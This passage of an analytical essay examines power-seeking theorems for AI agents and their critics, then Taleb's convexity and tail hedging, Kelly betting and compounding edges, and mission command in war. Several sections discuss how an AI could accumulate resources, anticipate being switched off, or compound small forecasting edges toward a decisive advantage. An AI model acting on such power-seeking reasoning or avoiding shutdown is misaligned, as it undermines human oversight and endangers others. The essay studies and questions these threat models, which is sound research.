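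The theorem needs a lot of symmetry. Turner and colleagues say that the conditions are hard to satisfy for the version that covers every γ. A version for agents that care only about long-run average reward applies more widely, but irregular randomness in the environment can break the symmetry. They also acknowledge that designers don't choose rewards at random. They say they have no formal account of when an agent's search for power would disempower others, and they only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense.

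### What counts as an option?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, challenges the counting argument with a thought experiment. He replaces the single off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has nine states and the robot has three rooms, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in three quarters of the arrangements, so by the same theorem most goals favour going there. If this is right, providing a Dreamland would be an easy way to make AI systems safe. But if a clever agent would regard Dreamland's states as much the same, the number of states is little help in predicting what it will do.

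This objection is serious because the count depends on how finely the modeller divides up the world, and a division is useful only if the agent cares about the differences. But some differences matter to many goals. Whatever an agent wants to build, it can do more with a working factory than with a thousand sheep.

Thorstad had already criticised the theorems in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). The 2026 paper adds that rearranging an agent's values reveals little about the agent if it learned those values. A man who helps an old lady across the street would rob her if the values he places on the two acts were swapped, but it doesn't follow that he nearly became a robber. As evidence that AI systems learn sensible values too, Thorstad reports that GPT-4o rejected the idea of giving everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. That is weak evidence, since a model can answer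 such a question correctly and still behave badly during a task. But he is right that the theorems don't show what training produces.

An agent may also decline to pursue something that would be useful to it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow observes that a billion dollars would help him, but that he won't try to earn it because he values the time more. Thorstad adds that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, and that agents threaten humanity only if they want power enough to accept catastrophe to get it. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that the instrumental convergence thesis depends on what it means to promote a goal, and that existing accounts of promotion don't support the frightening version of the thesis.

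Gallow does find some convergence. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are random, and asks which choices she is likely to make. If there are a hundred prizes and she can take today's or wait for another, today's has only a one in a hundred chance of being her favourite, so she will probably wait. Sia also tends to keep her present desires and to prefer acts that leave less to chance.

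Keeping more choices open can also be dangerous. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Most of her possible plans begin with roulette, so if she commits to a whole plan in advance, she will probably play, other things being equal. This example has the same weakness as Dreamland, because it assumes she might value being alive after one round very differently from being alive after two. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow said that plans to seek power also leave more to chance, and that he had no idea which tendency would be stronger.

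In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the thesis. He measures an agent's power by the set of lotteries it can choose from, where a lottery gives each final outcome a probability. If one position offers every lottery that another offers and some more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If the position extends the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get it. Survival usually qualifies, since a living agent can choose to do nothing, and so does free information, since an agent can ignore it.

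Most real choices open some options and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all such choices without more information about the agent's goals. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent veto any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to ½ and leaves the others at ⅙ each. An agent that likes three of the four outcomes prefers the veto, which guarantees it one of the three, while the other position gives it a ⅚ chance. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the other position, which gives it a ½ chance of that outcome instead of ⅓.

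The exception is near-absolute power, which is useful for almost any goal because it lets an agent bring about almost any outcome. Tarsney concludes that the thesis is most informative about agents with a good chance of gaining such power. It may have little predictive value in a world of many competing powers, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options. The argument from options is therefore partly circular as a reason to expect AI takeover, because it is strongest when takeover is already within reach.

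### The price of an open door

Options often have running costs. If the firm had to lease the factory site while it waited, it should pay at most $173 for the year. Someone who pays to keep ten options open but uses only one has to recover the cost of all ten from that one. Gallow points out that more options also take longer to think about, and having more of them than other people can cause resentment and competition.

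An agent that keeps all its options open may miss benefits that are available only to those who commit. A supplier may refuse to build special equipment for a customer who can leave at any time, and a student who never specialises will not become a surgeon.

In bargaining, an option can hurt its owner even if it costs nothing to keep. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described a house buyer who gains by giving up the option to pay more. The buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000. If the house is worth $20,000 to him, paying $17,000 no longer makes sense, because losing the bet would bring his total cost to $22,000. A seller who knows about the bet and has no better offer will accept $16,000.

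The opening inequality doesn't apply here, because the seller changes what she does when the buyer's options change. The tactic also requires some foresight. If the seller would rather keep the house than take less than $17,000, the buyer loses a good deal. If she has made a similar bet of her own, the two may never agree. An AI system known to correct its course easily might be a poor bargainer, since rivals would expect it to back down.

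Gallow describes a case in which an agent gives up resources to avoid free information. Yesterday a perfectly reliable predictor gave Sia 100 paperclips if it foresaw that she would hand one back today. She always picks the act that would be the best news about how many paperclips she has. If she learns the prediction before acting, she has no reason to hand one back, so the predictor will have foreseen this and given her nothing. If she stays ignorant, she hands one back and ends with 99. She will therefore give up 90 paperclips to stay ignorant, which leaves her with nine. If she could bind herself in advance to hand one back, she could keep those 90 and finish with 99.

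### Which options should one keep?

The firm needs little foresight to know that it should wait. If p is the chance that the price rises, building now is worth 2,000p − 400 and waiting is worth about 1,545p. Waiting is better for any p below 88%, so the managers can disagree widely about the price and still agree to wait. But they have to know that the two prices are possible, that they will soon learn which one will occur, that they can't reverse the decision to build, and that no rival is about to take the market. If learning the price takes four years, they should build now even if the other three conditions hold.

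Options that nobody has thought of are harder to keep deliberately. Money helps because it can buy many things its owner hasn't yet thought of, but only while other people will sell them. A stockpile of medicine has fewer uses but may be worth more in an epidemic, when money can't buy any. Choosing between them requires judging which markets could fail, but not predicting when.

Turner and colleagues' agents already know which options each action will leave open, because an optimal policy takes into account where every action can lead. A real agent has to estimate this. For example, an AI system that gathered money and computing power would have to predict how people would react, because they might confiscate the resources or switch the system off before it used any of them.

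## Can a strategy gain from volatility?

The firm that waited to build its factory gained from a more uncertain price because it could choose not to build if the price fell. Nassim Taleb, an essayist and former options trader, thinks this kind of asymmetry can largely replace foresight. In *Understanding Is a Poor Substitute for Convexity (Antifragility)* (2012), he claims that under enough uncertainty, people benefit more from improving the payoffs of their bets than from knowing what they are looking for.

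A payoff is convex if it gains more from a favourable change than it loses from an equal unfavourable one, so its graph bends upwards. Johan Jensen proved in 1906 that for a convex payoff f and an uncertain quantity X,

E[f(X)] ≥ f(E[X]).

When the payoff f is convex, meaning that it bends upwards, the average payoff is at least as large as the payoff from the average outcome, f(E[X]). A convex curve never falls below a straight line that touches it at the average outcome, and averaging along that line gives exactly f(E[X]). When the payoff is concave, meaning that it bends downwards, the average payoff is at most as large as f(E[X]).

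Astral Codex Ten's review of Taleb's *Antifragile* gives the example of a $1 option to buy oil for $10. Suppose oil now sells for $10 and is equally likely to rise or fall by a given amount. The table shows each person's average profit.

| Oil moves up or down by | Owner of the oil | Buyer of the option | Seller of the option |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | −$1 | $1 |
| $2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $6 | 0 | $2 | −$2 |
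| $100 | 0 | $49 | −$49 |

The average oil price is $10 in every row. The buyer gains from a wider spread because the option's payoff is convex, and the seller, whose payoff is concave, loses the same amount. But nobody who expected oil to move by $100 would sell the option for $1, so the value of Taleb's advice depends heavily on the price of a convex payoff.

### Push it both ways

Taleb and Douady (2012), in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, call something fragile if the harm from extreme events rises steeply when events become more spread out. They choose a centre Ω and a lower threshold K, where serious damage begins. If p(x) is the probability density of outcome x, they define

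s⁻ = ∫ (Ω − x)·p(x) dx over all x below Ω,
ξ = ∫ (Ω − x)·p(x) dx over all x below K.

The first integral, s⁻, measures the overall spread on the bad side, and the second, ξ, includes only the outcomes beyond the threshold K. Fragility is ∂ξ/∂s⁻, the rate at which extreme harm grows with the spread. If outcomes follow a bell curve, 10% more spread raises ξ by 56% when K is two standard deviations below the centre, and by 140% when K is three below. A small error in estimating the spread can therefore cause a large error in estimating extreme harm.

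Something is antifragile if its large gains grow with the spread while its large losses hardly change. A gambler who borrows to buy volatile shares may have enormous possible gains, but he fails the second condition because his losses grow too.

Taleb and Douady prove that fragility can come from a concave response to some source of stress. They can therefore test for it without probabilities, by changing an input by the same amount in both directions and comparing the results. In their example, a government forecasts 9% unemployment and a deficit of 200 billion. At 8% unemployment the deficit would be 75 billion, and at 10% it would be 550 billion. If those two rates are equally likely, the average deficit is 312.5 billion, which is 112.5 billion more than the government forecast, even though its unemployment forecast is right on average.

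They would test a bank the same way. If the bank reports its losses for a 15% fall in the stock market, they would also ask for its losses at 10% and 20%. If losses grow much more between 15% and 20% than between 10% and 15%, the bank probably has hidden risks in a bigger crash.

This test can miss a risk that begins at a larger fall than the ones tested. Suppose a bank has promised to cover its customers' losses beyond a 30% fall. It loses nothing at 10%, 15% or 20%. Taleb and Douady suggest also trying 25% and 30%, but the bank loses nothing there either, so the tester still has to imagine a large enough fall. Taleb and Douady also acknowledge that the test cannot detect a source of risk that the model leaves out.

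We can sometimes tell from survival whether harm grows faster than the size of a shock. If harm were proportional to height, about 9,000 jumps of one millimetre would hurt a person as much as one fall from thirty feet. People survive far more small shocks than that, so Taleb and Douady infer that large shocks do disproportionate harm. The argument is stronger for a coffee cup than for a person, because a person can heal between shocks.

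### Safe money and small bets

Taleb's best-known application is the barbell, which combines very safe holdings with a small share of risky bets that can lose no more than the stake. In one of Taleb and Douady's examples, an investor keeps 80% of a portfolio in cash or its equivalent, so no crash in the risky part can take the total below 80% of its starting value. That floor holds for only one round of bets. An investor who loses every bet and restores the 80–20 split each year has about a third of the money left after five years.

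Geman, Geman and Taleb (2014), in *Tail Risk Constraints and Maximum Entropy*, consider investors who must limit their extreme losses but know little else about the distribution of returns. They look for the distribution with the most entropy, which requires the fewest assumptions beyond those limits, and find that it is a barbell. This makes the barbell a natural choice for someone who knows very little, but it doesn't show that the risky bets make money.

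Taleb makes the same case for trial and error in research. A cook who adds a spice to hummus can keep the new recipe if it tastes better and discard it if it doesn't. If x is the change in quality, the cook's payoff is max(x, 0), which is convex. The first antimicrobial drugs followed hundreds of trials in the 1920s by researchers such as Gerhard Domagk, who tested dyes with little understanding of how they might work.

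Taleb advises spreading money over as many cheap trials as possible, because a few successes account for most of the gains. He says one trial in 1,000 can produce half the total, though he gives no source for the figure. If each trial has a one in 1,000 chance of such a success, a laboratory that runs 100 trials has about a 10% chance of finding one. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 3,000 trials.

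Taleb also says that five one-year options are worth far more than one five-year option. Suppose a line of research gains or loses one unit of value each year, with equal probability. A laboratory that can undo every bad year gains 2.5 units on average over five years, while one that must accept or reject the five-year result as a whole gains 0.94. This is a good argument for frequent exits where failures are reversible. But Taleb goes too far in claiming that strategic planning has never worked, since the first American transcontinental railway was a long-term plan that worked.

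Moontower Meta's *Taleb Lessons* names venture capital as another example of many small, equal bets. Suppose a fund puts $1 million into each of 50 start-ups. If 45 fail, four return the original stake and one returns $60 million, the fund turns $50 million into $64 million. If the winner returns only $40 million, the fund ends with $44 million and loses $6 million, even though the loss on each bet was capped and the gain was not. An investor who understood the start-ups well enough to recognise 20 of the failures in advance would spend only $30 million and profit in both cases. Taleb's simulation compares convex trial and error with knowledge that has no convexity, but it leaves out people who have both.

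### What protection costs

The best evidence on the price of convexity comes from put options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. A put gives its owner the right to sell at a fixed price, so it pays out in a crash. *Sizing the Risk* (2025) compares put sellers to insurers, who routinely collect more in premiums than they expect to pay out.

Dew-Becker and Giglio (2025), in *The Decline of the Variance Risk Premium*, studied puts that pay out when the index falls more than 5% in a month, using prices from 1987 to 2022. A put usually loses money because it is a bet against a market that rises on average. They removed this effect and divided the remaining average return by its volatility. The result was −0.6 until May 2012, so buyers overpaid by about as much, relative to the risk, as shareholders earned for owning the market. After that, it was 0.09, and the overpricing had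 disappeared. Harbourfront Technologies (2026) summarises a study of S&P 500 options from 1987 to 2025 that also finds no evidence of overpricing since about 2012.

Dew-Becker and Giglio attribute the change to option dealers. Before 2012, dealers had sold more protection than they had bought, and they charged extra for carrying the risk. Since then, they have bought as much protection as they have sold, or slightly more, and hedging has become cheaper.

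Even a fairly priced put costs its owner, on average, as much in lost returns as selling enough shares to reduce market exposure by the same amount. That can be substantial for someone who wants to own shares for their long-run returns.

A trader can also create convexity with feedback, by selling the index as it falls and buying it back as it rises. Dew-Becker and Giglio simulated these synthetic puts back to 1926. The puts made large gains in the five worst crashes and showed no sign of the overpricing found in real puts. But trading costs would have made the strategy impractical for most of the century, and it fails if prices jump before the trader can act, just as a stick falls if the person balancing it reacts too late.

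Fund managers disagree about whether to buy protection, and many of them sell products whose appeal depends on the answer. Advisor Perspectives' *Empirical Support for Tail Risk Strategies* (2020) cites a report that Universa, a fund manager that Taleb advises, made more than 4,000% in early 2020, when the S&P 500 fell by 34%. Taken at face value, that return on 1% of a portfolio would have more than covered the loss on the rest. But if the buyer loses the whole stake in every year without such a payoff, the strategy breaks even only if the payoff comes at least once in 41 years.

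AQR, an investment firm that offers rival strategies, is much less enthusiastic. According to The Irrelevant Investor, AQR found that puts lost money in each decade of a period of about 35 years, despite the crashes of 1987, 2008 and 2020. AQR's *Tail Risk Hedging* (2021) explains that puts gained in sharp falls, but a strategy of buying them continually soon spent those gains on more expensive puts. AMWatch's *An AQR warning and a 3,612 % return* reports AQR's finding that puts did best in short crashes but lagged in bad periods longer than about three years. AQR has an obvious interest in the result, but Dew-Becker and Giglio's analysis implies that even fairly priced puts lose money on average.

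Buying protection only at certain times doesn't reliably solve the problem. The CFA Institute (2015) summarises research in which puts were expensive whether the market expected calm or turbulence. Quantpedia's *Hedging Tail Risk with Robust VIXY Models* tested a rule that kept 80% of a portfolio in shares and used the rest to buy volatility futures when a signal indicated trouble. From December 2007 to July 2025, the portfolio earned 6.25% a year, compared with 10.52% for shares alone, so the hedged investor ended up with about half as much money.

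*Long Volatility Premium* (Dubach, 2026) reports a more favourable result from One River, another investment firm with an interest in the question. Over 40 years, adding puts and offsetting their bet against the market raised total returns and reduced losses. This is hard to reconcile with Dew-Becker and Giglio's figures for the years before 2012, which also exclude that bet.

### Who carries the other side?

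Convexity is cheap when its seller underestimates the spread of outcomes. Taleb says banks' record shows that betting against rare events doesn't pay. But buyers of index puts overpaid before 2012, so nobody can assume that other people underprice disasters.

Research differs because nobody sells the chance of a discovery. A firm that tests a thousand compounds pays for the tests, but a successful drug doesn't have to make anyone else poorer. Taleb calls this a free option, which is true only if the trials cost nothing. He also describes genetic mutations as free, but that is true at most for the species, since a harmful mutation may kill the organism that carries it.

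Limited liability, which protects shareholders from a company's debts, creates convexity by moving losses to other people. Suppose a company has assets of $100 million and owes $80 million, so its shareholders own $20 million. It then takes a gamble that raises or lowers its assets by $60 million with equal probability. If it wins, the shareholders have $80 million. If it loses, they have nothing and the lenders recover only $40 million. On average, the gamble moves $20 million from the lenders to the shareholders. Lenders who expect this will charge more interest or forbid the gamble. If they expect a government rescue, they may do neither, and taxpayers carry the risk.

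### Is antifragility a new idea?

Advisor Perspectives' *Nassim Nicholas Taleb to Prevail in an Uncertain World Get Convex* (2013) describes antifragility as convexity under a new name. Taleb hardly disputes this. In *Letter to the Editor of the Guardian Book Review Section*, his reply to a hostile review by the political scientist David Runciman, he says that convexity is his book's central idea and that the book refers to it and related concepts 607 times.

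A more serious objection is that the term "antifragility" blurs the older idea of convexity. Convexity means that uneven stress is better than the same amount spread evenly. Falkenblog (2019) points out that hormesis, in which a small dose of something harmful makes an organism stronger, shows only that some stress is better than none, so it is not an example of convexity. The right test, from *(Anti)Fragility and Convex Responses in Medicine* (2018), is whether 140% of a dose followed by 60% works better than two normal doses. Falkenblog adds that most readers take only a general lesson about resilience from Taleb, and this criticism seems fair.

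Other critics compare Taleb's research policy to buying lottery tickets, which have convex payoffs and lose money on average. Taleb replies that lotteries are artificial, with overpriced tickets and a known top prize, while the gains from research have no known limit. That is a real difference, but gains with no known limit can still average less than the cost of the trials.

The psychologist Michael Shermer, reviewing *Antifragile* in *Nature*, treated antifragility as a claim derived from empirical data. Taleb, in *‘Antifragility’ as a mathematical idea*, answers that people can tell whether an item is fragile without knowing its history or predicting rare events, as long as they know whether harm or benefit accelerates as the stress increases. He is right that this doesn't require a forecast of the event, but it does require knowing which way the payoff curves over the whole range of possible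 outcomes. A barbell also needs a reliable limit on the loss. Even then, a buyer has to judge whether the price is worth paying. An investor offered Universa's 2020 payoff has to decide whether such crashes come more than once in 41 years, though not in which year the next one will come.

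## Can small advantages compound into a dominant position?

An investor who finds a favourable bet still has to decide how much to stake. Staking too much can ruin them even if every bet is in their favour, and staking too little gains them hardly anything. John Kelly, an engineer at Bell Labs, worked out the stake that makes wealth grow fastest. With his rule, someone who can forecast only the next event, and only slightly better than chance, could become very rich.

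### How much to stake

Suppose a bettor wins an even-money bet with probability p, loses it with probability q = 1 − p, and stakes a fraction f of current wealth each time. A win multiplies the bettor's wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over many bets the share of wins settles at p, so the logarithm of wealth grows per bet by

g(f) = p·ln(1 + f) + q·ln(1 − f).

The slope of this curve is p/(1 + f) − q/(1 − f), which is zero when

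f = p − q = 2p − 1.

With p = 0.52, the best stake is 4% of wealth. Growth is then about 0.0008 per bet, so wealth doubles in about 870 bets. The table compares this stake with others for a bettor who starts with $1.

| Stake | Growth per bet | Wealth after 520 wins and 480 losses | Average wealth after 1,000 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0006 | $1.82 | $2.22 |
| 4% | 0.0008 | $2.23 | $4.95 |
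| 8% | about 0 | $1.00 | $24 |
| 12% | −0.0024 | $0.09 | $120 |

The averages in the last column keep rising because a few very lucky bettors win enormous sums, but most people who stake 12% lose nearly everything. Thorp (2006) explains in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market* that above the zero-growth stake, wealth almost surely falls towards zero in the long run, even though every bet favours the bettor.

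A bettor who thinks their chance of winning is 0.54 when it is really 0.52 will stake 8% of their money, and it will not grow. Staking half the Kelly amount keeps three quarters of the growth. Someone unsure of their edge should therefore stake less than the formula recommends, for much the same reason engineers leave a safety margin.

### What a tip is worth

In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) imagines a gambler who gets tips about baseball games over a noisy private wire and can still bet at the original odds. If the bookmaker takes no cut, the tips raise the growth rate of the gambler's money, measured in doublings per bet, by exactly their mutual information with the results. A tip that is right 52% of the time about an evenly matched game carries 0.0012 bits, so it adds 0.0012 doublings per bet.

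If the bookmaker takes a cut, the gain can be smaller. For example, if a winning dollar earns only 90 cents, the 52% tip is worthless because the bet loses money on average. Andrew Barron and Thomas Cover proved in 1988 that mutual information is an upper limit on the gain in investment markets generally.

Gains compound from one bet to the next, so many weak forecasts can replace a strong one. Someone with a perfect forecast of one even-money event ten years away can double their money once. Someone whose forecasts are right 52% of the time, and who bets at even money every four days, will typically do as well in that time. But growth is roughly proportional to the square of the edge, so weak forecasts are worth much less than their accuracy might suggest. A forecaster who is right 60% of the time doubles their money in 34 bets, and the 52% forecaster has to bet 25 times as often to match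 that growth.

The bettor doesn't have to plan far ahead either. *Asymptotic Optimality and Asymptotic Equipartition Properties of Log-Optimum Investment* (Algoet and Cover, 1988) proves that an investor gets the best long-run growth by maximizing the expected logarithm of the next period's return, given what is known so far. The result holds however the market's returns depend on the past, but the investor has to know the probabilities of the next period's returns.

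Compounding is a problem for Barak and Edelman's argument that AI's advantage shrinks over long horizons. An AI system that could forecast better than people only a few days ahead could still build a long-run lead by betting on those forecasts repeatedly. But its edge would be smaller if people had the same forecasting tools, and halving the edge cuts the growth rate to a quarter.

### Is the fastest growth the best goal?

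Leo Breiman's 1961 paper *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* gave Kelly's rule its mathematical foundations. It showed that someone who follows the rule ends up infinitely far ahead of anyone whose strategy stays essentially different. It also showed that, for typical games, the rule's expected time to reach a target exceeds any other strategy's by at most a fixed number of bets, however large the target. These results are about a very long run. With a 52% coin, someone who stakes the 4% that Kelly's rule prescribes needs about 27,000 bets to have a 95% chance of being ahead of someone who stakes 2%.

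Breiman could not find the fastest strategy for reaching a fixed target. He conjectured that it would follow Kelly's rule until the bettor was close enough to the target, then try to win the rest in a single bet. Hayes (2011) gave a counterexample in *How Not to Win a Million Dollars*.

The economist Paul Samuelson had a more basic objection. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, an essay from 1979 (Samuelson 2011), he grants that the Kelly bettor will very probably beat him in the long run, but he has his own taste for risk and isn't trying to beat other people. Kelly's rule maximizes expected utility only for someone whose utility is the logarithm of wealth, so that each doubling is worth as much as the last. If utility is −1/wealth, which gives losses more weight, the best stake on the 52% coin is 2% of wealth. If utility is the square root of wealth, the best stake is about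 8%, even though wealth typically won't grow at that stake.

William Ziemba, who has long promoted Kelly's rule, accepts that a large edge and hundreds of bets don't guarantee a good result. *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (Ziemba, 2016) reports a simulation in which bettors start with $1,000 and make 700 bets, each with an average profit of 14% of the stake. In 1,000 runs, full Kelly stakes produced a median of $17,269, and 166 runs ended with more than $100,000. But 13% of the runs failed to make a profit, and the worst ended with $18. With half the stake, the median was $8,043, fewer than 5% of runs failed to make a profit, and the worst ended with $145.

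Eden, Larry Samuelson (a different economist) and Steiner (2025) developed this objection further in *The Importance of Unlikely Events*. They study investors whose attitude to a given percentage risk doesn't depend on how rich they are. Over a long horizon, such an investor chooses the Kelly portfolio for a distorted set of probabilities. On the 52% coin, the person with utility −1/wealth bets as a Kelly bettor would on a 51% coin, and the person with square-root utility bets as a Kelly bettor would on a 54% coin. These investors' choices depend on runs of luck that almost certainly won't happen but would matter a great deal if they did.

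Eden and colleagues also find that these investors would not give up any of their long-run growth rate to learn how many good and bad years lie ahead. Their plan already suits the one overall frequency that matters most to them. Kelly's gambler, by contrast, gains from every tip about the next game, because it arrives in time to change a particular bet.

### The ergodicity debate

In 2019 the physicist Ole Peters argued in *Nature Physics* that economic theory wrongly assumes ergodicity, which means that an average over many people equals one person's average over time. Wealth in a repeated bet isn't ergodic. In the table, bettors who stake 12% have an average of $120 after 1,000 bets, but a typical bettor has nine cents. Peters proposes that people maximize the growth of their wealth over time, which for repeated percentage bets means following Kelly's rule.

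*The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) overstates its case in claiming that anyone who maximizes expected utility is guaranteed to lose actual utility over time unless their utility function fits the way their wealth changes. The cautious bettor who stakes 2% gives up some growth but almost surely gets richer, and so gains utility.

Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, compares Peters's approach with expected utility theory for an investor who divides money between shares and a safe asset. If shares earn μ on average with volatility σ, and the safe asset earns r, Peters's approach puts (μ − r)/σ² of the investor's wealth in shares. Expected utility theory divides that figure by the investor's risk aversion, so the two give the same answer when risk aversion is 1. Toda objects that Peters has no comparable answer for someone who also earns a salary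 and has to decide how much to spend each year. That is a serious gap, but "pseudoscience" is unfair because Toda admits that the rule for shares is testable.

Toda also cites papers that accuse Peters of misunderstanding expected utility theory, including a reply by Doctor, Wakker and Wang. The main experimental evidence for Peters's view comes from *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*. Its subjects behaved as if they had roughly logarithmic utility when gambles multiplied their wealth, and roughly linear utility when gambles added to or subtracted from it. Toda notes that critics have disputed this experiment too. Even if its findings are right, they show only that people sometimes maximize growth, not that Samuelson was wrong to want something else.

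### Sixty-one people and a coin

Knowing the odds is not enough to make money from them. Haghani and Dewey (2017), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, gave 61 people, mostly finance and economics students and young finance professionals, $25 each to bet on a simulated coin and told them it would land heads 60% of the time. Players had half an hour, enough for about 300 flips, and could bet any amount of their money on either side. Winnings were capped at $250, which players learned only when a bet could reach the cap.

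Kelly's rule is to stake 20% on heads every time. In Haghani and Dewey's simulations, anyone who steadily staked 10% to 20% had a 95% chance of reaching the cap. Only 21% of the players reached it, even though that figure includes everyone who finished with at least $200. Another 28% went bust, finishing with less than $2. Eighteen players bet everything on a single flip, and 41 bet on tails at least once. The average stake was a sensible 15%, but individual players varied their stakes erratically.

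The 95% benchmark is somewhat high, because the players averaged only 119 flips each, and some had stopped because they had no money left. Even so, the experiment shows that people can waste a large, known edge. A program that follows a fixed rule would not waste it, but the program would have no such advantage over people who had learned the rule.

The cap also makes overbetting less harmful than it would be over a long run of bets. Staking 40% of the bankroll each time gives slightly negative growth, yet it reached the cap in about 70% of simulations, because a lucky streak is enough to turn $25 into $250. A bettor who only needs to reach a target can therefore benefit from stakes that would ruin them if they kept playing.

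### What can stop the compounding

Kelly points out that his rule applies only if the gambler can reinvest. If the gambler's wife lets him bet a dollar a week but not his winnings, he should stake the whole dollar on whichever bet has the highest average payoff. His gains then add up but don't compound, and neither do those of an adviser who earns a fixed salary for good forecasts.

The bets also have to be reasonably independent. Suppose a fund makes ten bets at once, each with a 52% chance of winning, and stakes 4% of its wealth on each. If they are independent, the fund grows nearly ten times as fast as with one bet at a time. If the same event decides all ten, the fund is in effect staking 40% on one coin flip, and its wealth typically halves every ten rounds. A thousand copies of one AI model might have this problem, since they would tend to make the same mistakes.

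According to *Pointwise Partial Information Decomposition using the Specificity and Ambiguity Lattices* (2018), a Kelly gambler with inside information can lose money on a race but never goes bust, because the gambler bets something on every horse that could win. The gambler can still lose everything by wrongly giving the winning horse no chance, and can suffer large losses without going bust. Someone who makes many small bets at the full Kelly stake has about a 50% chance of at some point falling to half their starting money, compared with about one in eight at half the stake. The full stake is therefore too risky for a firm whose lenders would close it down at that point.

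Some risks of ruin don't depend on the size of the stake. The 52% bettor typically needs about 8,600 bets to multiply their wealth by a thousand. If each bet also carries a 0.01% chance of something that ends the game, such as arrest, the bettor has a 42% chance of surviving that many bets. If the risk per bet is 0.1%, the chance of surviving falls to about one in 5,600. Small edges are especially vulnerable to such risks because they take so many bets to produce a large gain.

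### When the winner becomes the market

Breiman's bettor has an infinitely wealthy friend who matches every bet. Real bettors win from people with limited money, and large bets change the odds. Kelly noted that people will stake more on a profitable bet, which lowers the payout, and he thought the same probably happened in stock markets.

*Cell behavior in the face of uncertainty* (2023) explains that in Kelly's horse race, the growth rate of a gambler's money equals the distance of the bookmaker's probabilities from the true ones, minus the distance of the gambler's own. Distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. A gambler therefore profits only if their probabilities are more accurate than the bookmaker's.

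Suppose a coin lands heads 52% of the time, and one trader in a betting pool knows this while everyone else thinks the coin is fair. The informed trader starts with 1% of the money. The pool pays out everything it takes in, and all the traders follow Kelly's rule, which here means splitting all their money between heads and tails in proportion to the probabilities they assign. Each heads multiplies the informed trader's wealth, relative to everyone else's, by 0.52/0.50 = 1.04, and each tails multiplies it by 0.48/0.50 = 0.96. The informed trader typically owns half the money after about 5,700 flips and 99% after about 11,500.

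But the trader's bets also move the odds towards the truth. When the trader owns half the pool, the growth rate of their wealth is a quarter of what it was at the start. Their wealth can grow at most a hundredfold, because the pool holds no more money to win.

Rivals who learn can do much better. Suppose everyone else starts by giving the 52% theory a 1% chance and updates that belief after each flip. They do at least as well as if they had given 1% of their money to someone who bets as the informed trader does. The informed trader's wealth can therefore grow at most a hundredfold relative to theirs, and the informed trader can never own more than about half the pool.

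In 1992 the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley studied more realistic markets and showed that if all traders save at the same rate, one with correct beliefs who follows Kelly's rule will eventually hold nearly all the wealth, provided nobody else's bets are as good. A trader with correct beliefs but a different attitude to risk can lose out to someone with less accurate beliefs whose bets are closer to Kelly's. In 2006 they let traders choose how much to save. They found that if traders are equally patient and can bet on every possible event, survival depends on how accurate their beliefs are, whatever their attitude to risk. If there are events they can't bet on, traders with less accurate beliefs may survive or even win.

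Evidence from investment funds suggests that scale reduces an edge, though how much is uncertain. Joseph Chen, Harrison Hong and colleagues found in 2004 that American mutual funds' returns fell as the funds grew, especially among funds that held small, hard-to-trade shares. In 2015 Lubos Pastor, Robert Stambaugh and Lucian Taylor found strong evidence that a fund's ability to beat the market declines as the whole industry grows. Their estimates also pointed to a decline as the fund itself grows, but this effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero once they corrected for biases.

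### From wealth to power

These results make it plausible that a system with slightly better short-range forecasts could become very rich, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it could gain a decisive strategic advantage. A market lets a trader make thousands of small, separate bets, learn the results quickly, and collect the winnings from people who still want to trade. A government deciding whether to start a war has few such bets and can't choose to risk exactly 4% of its power.

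Courts and brokers also enforce a trader's winnings. A state that feared a trader's growing wealth could tax or freeze it, or ban the trader from the market. Losing rivals can pool their resources or refuse to deal. The informed trader's rise to 99% of the pool depends on everyone else continuing to bet with all their money.

Kelly's formula treats the edge as fixed, but a company or an AI system could spend its winnings on better data and more computing power. If this raised its success rate from 52% to 54%, it would grow four times as fast. It might also gain from inventions that create new wealth, so that the size of an existing pool would not limit it. Whether these gains would outpace its shrinking edge and its rivals' resistance depends on technology and politics, which the mathematics of betting doesn't cover.

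## Does adaptive command beat detailed planning in war?

An enemy army tries to spoil its opponent's forecasts and corrections. The Prussian field marshal Helmuth von Moltke concluded that a general cannot plan a whole campaign in advance. In an 1871 essay excerpted on the quotations website WIST, he wrote that no plan of operations extends with any certainty past the first contact with the enemy's main force. He reasoned that victory or defeat in a battle changes the situation so much that nobody can see beyond it.

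People usually shorten Moltke's remark to "no plan survives contact with the enemy", which is a stronger claim. He planned in great detail what came before contact, including the railway timetables that took his troops to the frontier. After each major battle he planned again from the new situation, much as a model predictive controller does after each measurement.

### Orders that leave out the method

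Mission command means telling subordinates the purpose of an operation and letting them choose the method. The US Army's manual *Mission Command* (2019) traces the idea to the reforms that followed Napoleon's defeat of Prussia at Jena in 1806. Under *Auftragstaktik*, as the Germans called it, a commander set a goal and a time limit and supplied the means. Subordinates had to act on what they saw, even if that meant breaking an earlier order.

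Ulysses Grant's instructions to William Sherman in 1864, during the American Civil War, are an example from outside Prussia. Grant told Sherman to break up the Confederate army facing him and damage the enemy's resources as far inland as he could. He didn't give Sherman a campaign plan but asked to see Sherman's own, which Sherman sent in a letter dated six days after Grant's.

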